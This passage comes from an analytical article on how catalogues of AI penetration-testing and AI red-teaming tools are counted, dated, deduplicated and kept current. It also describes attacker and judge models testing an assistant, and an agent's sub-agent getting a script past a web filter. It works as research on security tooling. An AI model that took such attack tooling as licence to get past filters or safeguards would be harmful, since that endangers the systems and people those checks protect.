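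The 32 also include several kinds of software that his definition excludes. "A copilot only advises; an agent takes actions," he writes, yet he describes three of his entries as advisers to a human. Applying stricter rules one after another shrinks the list quickly:

| Rule | Entries it removes | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole catalogue | None | 32 |
| Leave out advisers | PentestGPT, Nebula, AI-OPS | 29 |
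| Leave out connectors | HexStrike AI, AutoPentest-AI, PentestMCP | 26 |
| Leave out instructions for a coding agent | Raptor, pentest-ai-agents | 24 |
| Leave out programs that analyse code without attacking a running system | VulnHuntr, VulHunt | 22 |
| Leave out the finalists of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | Seven systems | 15 |

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran that contest for systems that find and repair flaws in source code. The systems are impressive, but they are not tools for testing a company's network.

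Some of the removals are debatable, because HexStrike AI advertises agents of its own and PentestGPT's current version runs without a person, although Cankurt describes the 2023 version. Putting both back raises the count to 17. A reader could therefore defend any number from 15 to 32 for the same catalogue.

Mindgard's 41 has similar problems. At least nine entries don't attack AI systems at all:

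- Galah is a honeypot, a decoy that uses a language model to answer intruders.
- Gepetto, GPT-WPRE, IATelligence and Tenable's Ghidra scripts help people understand compiled programs.
- BurpGPT looks for flaws in ordinary web traffic.
- Meerkat displays data, and Granica masks sensitive data.
- Guardrails-AI filters what a model receives and produces.

The total also includes two "honorable mentions" and LLMFuzzer, which Mindgard describes as unmaintained. PyRIT and the Microsoft service built on it are separate entries.

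### Seventy tools in eighteen months

According to Hadrian's article, fewer than five AI penetration-testing tools existed before GPT-4, which it dates to April 2023, and the other 65 or more came out in the following 18 months.

These dates are inconsistent. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and 18 months from April 2023 ends in October 2024. But the article also discusses Subwiz (November 2024), AutoPentester (October 2025, according to Hadrian) and CyberStrikeAI (8 November 2025). The article doesn't print its list of 70, so it's not certain which of these Hadrian counted. CyberStrikeAI is almost certainly one of them, because the article spends several paragraphs on it as an example of the trend. HexStrike AI, another of its examples, depends on the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic didn't release until late 2024.

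Hadrian may have meant the 18 months before its count in March 2026, but that period would start in September 2024, after PentestGPT and several other early tools had appeared. The most natural period is the three years from GPT-4's release to the count. Sixty-five tools in three years is 1.8 a month, while 65 in 18 months would be 3.6, so the headline roughly doubles the growth rate.

Hadrian's other publications also differ slightly from the article. The *Factsheet* says 90% of the 70 tools appeared after GPT-4, which leaves seven earlier ones, compared with fewer than five in the article. The *Infographic* sorts the field into eight categories instead of the article's seven, with new ones for "cyber assistants" and "LLM infrastructure". The total of 70 may still be right, but it is poor evidence of how fast the field grew.

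Even with correct dates, a catalogue made in 2026 tends to exaggerate growth, because a research prototype from 2021 may have vanished while nearly everything from 2025 is still easy to find. Starlog, a site that reviews code repositories, describes a public list of AI hacking agents with entries from 2021 and 2022, mostly academic proofs of concept. Whether "fewer than five" tools existed before GPT-4 depends on whether those entries count as tools.

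Hadrian's count was out of date within about two months. On 20 May, Hadrian (2026) released OpenHack, a free tool that reviews source code from inside Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. It would fit Hadrian's vulnerability discovery category and Cankurt's equivalent tier. Peng and colleagues would have left it out because they considered only black-box tools.

### When two entries are one tool

Counting each name once can overstate the number of tools, because one tool may appear under two names. WhiteRabbitNeo, a language model for security work, is now called Deep Hat, so someone combining an old list with a new one could count it twice. Hadrian's article describes an agent called Excalibur whose results match those that Deng and colleagues reported for PentestGPT v2, so the two names almost certainly refer to the same system.

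It is just as easy to mistake different tools with similar names for one tool. "PentestAgent" is both an academic system from 2025 and a separate open-source project by a group called GH05TCREW. AutoPentest, AutoPentest-AI and AutoPentester are three different tools. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* lists a platform called CyberStrike, which is also the abbreviation that Peng and colleagues use for CyberStrikeAI. The name alone doesn't show whether both refer to the same software.

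Counting code repositories instead of names solves some of these problems but creates others. A fork, which is a copy of a project that somebody else develops further, starts with a new repository but the same behaviour as the original. After a year of separate work, a test of the original may reveal little about the fork. For anybody who wants to know how well PentestGPT works, the original and GH05TCREW's modification, which took part in the April experiment, are two tools.

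Connectors raise a different problem, because one counted tool can include another. According to its package page, pentest-ai can load HexStrike AI's server and use the security programs it offers. Cankurt lists both. Each works without the other, so they are separate products, but adding up the security programs they offer would count many twice.

Instruction sets are harder to count because they may contain no program. Cankurt counts pentest-ai-agents as one project, although it consists of 28 sub-agents for Claude Code. He points out that developers can change such an agent by editing a text file. Anyone can therefore publish a variation in an afternoon. A count that treated each variation as a new tool would soon mostly measure how many people had edited a prompt.

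A specialised model is better described as a component than as a complete tool, because it can't scan or attack anything until a scaffold runs its commands. Resecurity nevertheless mentions a model called CyberStrike-OffSec-35B alongside complete platforms, and Hadrian makes the same mistake by including a category for models without guardrails.

A workable rule is to count a scaffold once for as long as the same line of development continues, whatever its developers call it. A fork counts as a new tool when it behaves so differently that test results for one no longer apply to the other. A new version doesn't add to the count, but it may need a new test. For example, PyRIT 1.0 was still PyRIT, even though it dropped the programming interfaces that older scripts used. The same rule should apply to Deep Hat, which is a model. Hadrian reports that Deep Hat's developers trained the second major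 version on 1.7 million examples, up from 100,000, so results for the first version may be a poor guide to the second.

### Estimating what the lists missed

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the whole field, by the same mark-and-recapture method that a team can use to estimate undiscovered weaknesses:

estimated total = entries on list one × entries on list two / entries on both lists

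Suppose 25 of Cankurt's 39 tools are also among Hadrian's 70. Hadrian would then have found 64% of the tools in Cankurt's independent list. If it also found 64% of the whole field, the field would have 70 × 39 / 25, or about 109 tools. If only 15 tools were on both lists, the estimate would be 182. Counting only the 32 entries that Cankurt printed would lower the estimates to about 90 for an overlap of 25 and 149 for an overlap of 15.

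These are hypothetical overlaps, because Hadrian's article names only some of its 70 tools. Cankurt's list and the 13 frameworks in the April experiment allow a real comparison. Only PentestGPT and VulnBot are on both, which gives:

13 × 32 / 2 = 208

This figure is very uncertain. If the 13 are a random sample of the field, two matches give a 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 1,700 for the total. Chapman's version of the formula, which statisticians often use for small overlaps, adds one to each number and subtracts one from the result, giving 153.

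The first estimate depends heavily on how one tool is classified. If GH05TCREW's PentestGPT counts as a different tool from the original, only VulnBot appears on both lists and the estimate doubles to 416. But Cankurt also lists GH05TCREW's PentestAgent, and if that is the same program under another name, the lists still have two tools in common.

The estimate also assumes that the two lists are independent, but well-known tools tend to be on both. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software lists, files HexStrike AI under a dozen sub-categories, from "Chatbots" to "DevOps & Infrastructure". Someone compiling a list would be unlikely to miss it, whereas a student's project with no documentation may not be on any list.

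Suppose the field has 200 tools, 40 of them well known. Two compilers work separately, and each finds 80% of the well-known tools and 10% of the others:

- Each list has 32 well-known tools and 16 others, or 48 in all.
- On average, about 26 well-known tools and 2 others are on both lists, or 27 before rounding each group.
- The estimated total is 48 × 48 / 27, or about 85.

The true total is more than twice as high. The two lists overlap mostly because both compilers found the famous tools, but under the formula, that overlap implies that few tools are missing.

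Compilers who search in different places cause the opposite error. Peng and colleagues searched competition entries as well as papers and public code, and included some tools that came without instructions for running them. Cankurt gave the most attention to projects with many users, good documentation or benchmark results. This difference may be part of the reason their lists have little in common, in which case 208 is too high. Mindgard's list and Cankurt's have no entries in common, so the formula would divide by zero. The lack of overlap is a sign that the two lists cover different kinds of software.

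Merging Cankurt's list of 32 tools with the 13 from the experiment gives a firmer figure of 43 different tools, if both versions of PentestGPT count as one. At least that many open-source projects met Cankurt's loose definition by early 2026. Nobody has the data to say whether the true number was closer to 100 or to 500.

### Owners, names and dead projects

A list can go out of date even if no new tools appear. HiddenLayer, Lakera, CalypsoAI, Robust Intelligence and Promptfoo all became known for testing or protecting AI systems. A "top five" from May 2026 that presented them as independent companies would have been wrong about four:

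| Company | Buyer | Date of the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 9 March 2026 |
| HiddenLayer | None listed by Mindgard in September 2026 | – |

Even a list that records acquisitions can get them wrong. Mindgard's September update wrongly lists Databricks as the buyer of Robust Intelligence and claims that the product now ships inside Databricks, which would lead customers to contact the wrong company. The entry for Lakera's product doesn't mention Lakera's acquisition by Check Point.

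A tool can stay almost unchanged after a sale, or it can disappear as a separate product. Promptfoo kept its name and open licence after its sale. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025 and, according to Mindgard, folded Protect AI's red-teaming product, Recon, into Prisma AIRS. A list that includes both Protect AI and Prisma AIRS may therefore count the same software twice, and a list with only the old name directs buyers to a product that is no longer sold separately.

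An open-source tool's code usually stays online after its developers stop work, so abandonment is easy to overlook. LLMFuzzer has had no active maintenance since 2024, and Mindgard now recommends CyberArk's FuzzyAI instead, but LLMFuzzer still counts towards the 41. Tools can also change maintainers. CleverHans, a library for attacking image classifiers and other models, began with support from Google Brain, and the University of Toronto now maintains it.

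The date of the last release is a helpful but imperfect sign. A small program that does one job may need no changes for a year, but a jailbreak library left unchanged that long is much less useful because model developers have had time to train against its prompts.

New tools probably cause more error than sales or abandonment. Hadrian's figures give an average of 1.8 new tools a month, and at that rate a list from March would lack about 16 by December. The actual number may be higher, because Cankurt says most of the projects in his catalogue were less than 18 months old in April.

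Investment is also likely to keep changing the number of tools. Cankurt's table of commercial companies adds up to $665 million in funding, including $120 million that XBOW raised in March 2026. The table gives $186 million for Horizon3 but leaves out the $250 million round that Dina reported in 2026, which alone would raise the total to about $915 million. Mindgard raised another $30 million in August. These sums don't measure how many tools exist or how well they work, but companies with this much money are likely to release more products and buy some of the existing ones.

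### The same code with a new model

A tool's behaviour can change without any change to its code. In the April experiment, Peng and colleagues classified XBow-Competition as a single-agent system because it never used its built-in sub-agent in the main tests, which ran on DeepSeek. When they replaced DeepSeek with Claude Opus 4.6, the main agent began to delegate work on a few of the harder tasks.

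In one of these tasks, the agent had to make a web page run a script despite a filter. The main agent recognised the type of flaw and passed the job to a sub-agent. The sub-agent started with an empty context, so the main agent's failed attempts didn't distract it, and it completed the attack. A table of tools by architecture would have to list XBow-Competition as single-agent with one model and multi-agent with another.

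The models also used the same programs differently. GPT-5.2 tended to write Python scripts that built an attack, sent it and processed the reply, while DeepSeek tended to send individual requests from the command line. A firewall rule or logging system that a company had designed around one of these patterns might work less well after the model changed.

Users don't always choose when the model changes. pentest-ai can run on the user's Claude subscription, with Claude Code deciding which pentest-ai functions to call. If Anthropic replaces the default model in Claude Code, pentest-ai may find more flaws or refuse more requests, even without a new release. Its own code also changes quickly. Cankurt gave it more than 150 security programs in April, and according to the page for a later version, it has more than 200.

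AI red-teaming tools have the same problem twice over, because both the attacker and the scorer may be language models. Suppose the online shop runs the same version of an orchestrator in March and September, and the number of goals reached rises from 8 to 12 out of 20. The assistant may have become less safe, the attacker model may have improved, or the judge may have become less strict. To find out, the team could:

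1. Rescore the saved March conversations with the September judge.
2. Run the September attacker against a saved copy of the March assistant.

If the new judge still counts 8 successes in the March conversations, the new judge probably doesn't explain the rise. If the September attacker then reaches about 12 goals against the old assistant, the attacker has probably improved. With only 20 goals, the team would need to repeat the runs to be reasonably sure.

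The second check works only if the team can still run the exact model behind the March assistant. If the provider has withdrawn it, the team can at least keep the attacker and judge fixed from now on.

### Registers with dates and rules

A register that recorded these changes would be more useful than another ranking. Among the established security organisations, OWASP AI Exchange comes closest to providing one. Its testing guide reviews tools for testing AI systems and separates those for predictive AI, such as fraud detectors, from those for generative AI. It deliberately leaves out conventional penetration testing, which other guides cover, so it can't serve as a register of agentic penetration-testing tools. No public body appears to keep a dated register of both AI red-teaming tools and agentic penetration-testing tools.

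Individuals have made some progress. *Attacking AI Tooling*, a page from the online catalogue that also contains *AI for Pentesting*, separates tools that attack AI systems from tools that use AI for penetration tests. It records each tool's licence, its GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) and the month in which the compiler last saw activity. Its entry for Promptfoo lists OpenAI as the owner and marks the tool "Active (Apr 2026)". By December that information was eight months old, but readers could see its age from the date.

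The public list that Starlog describes gives each agent's release date and, where possible, its benchmark results. A release date never goes out of date, which makes it good for measuring growth. It doesn't show whether anyone still maintains the tool, so a register needs the date of the last check as well. A complete entry for Promptfoo might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Present and former names | Promptfoo |
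| Kind of tool | AI red-teaming tool |
| Derived from, or contains | Own code; can load HarmBench's prompts |
| Owner | OpenAI, which announced the purchase on 9 March 2026 |
| Licence | MIT |
| Last activity seen | April 2026 |
| Models behind any published result | Attacker, judge and target, each with its version |

If each entry takes 15 minutes to check, a monthly update of such a register with 70 entries would take 17.5 hours, or more than two working days. Software could collect release dates, licences and changes of repository name, but a person would still have to confirm who owns a product and decide whether a fork has become a separate tool. Publishing the rule for those decisions would let readers who disagree with it recount the entries.
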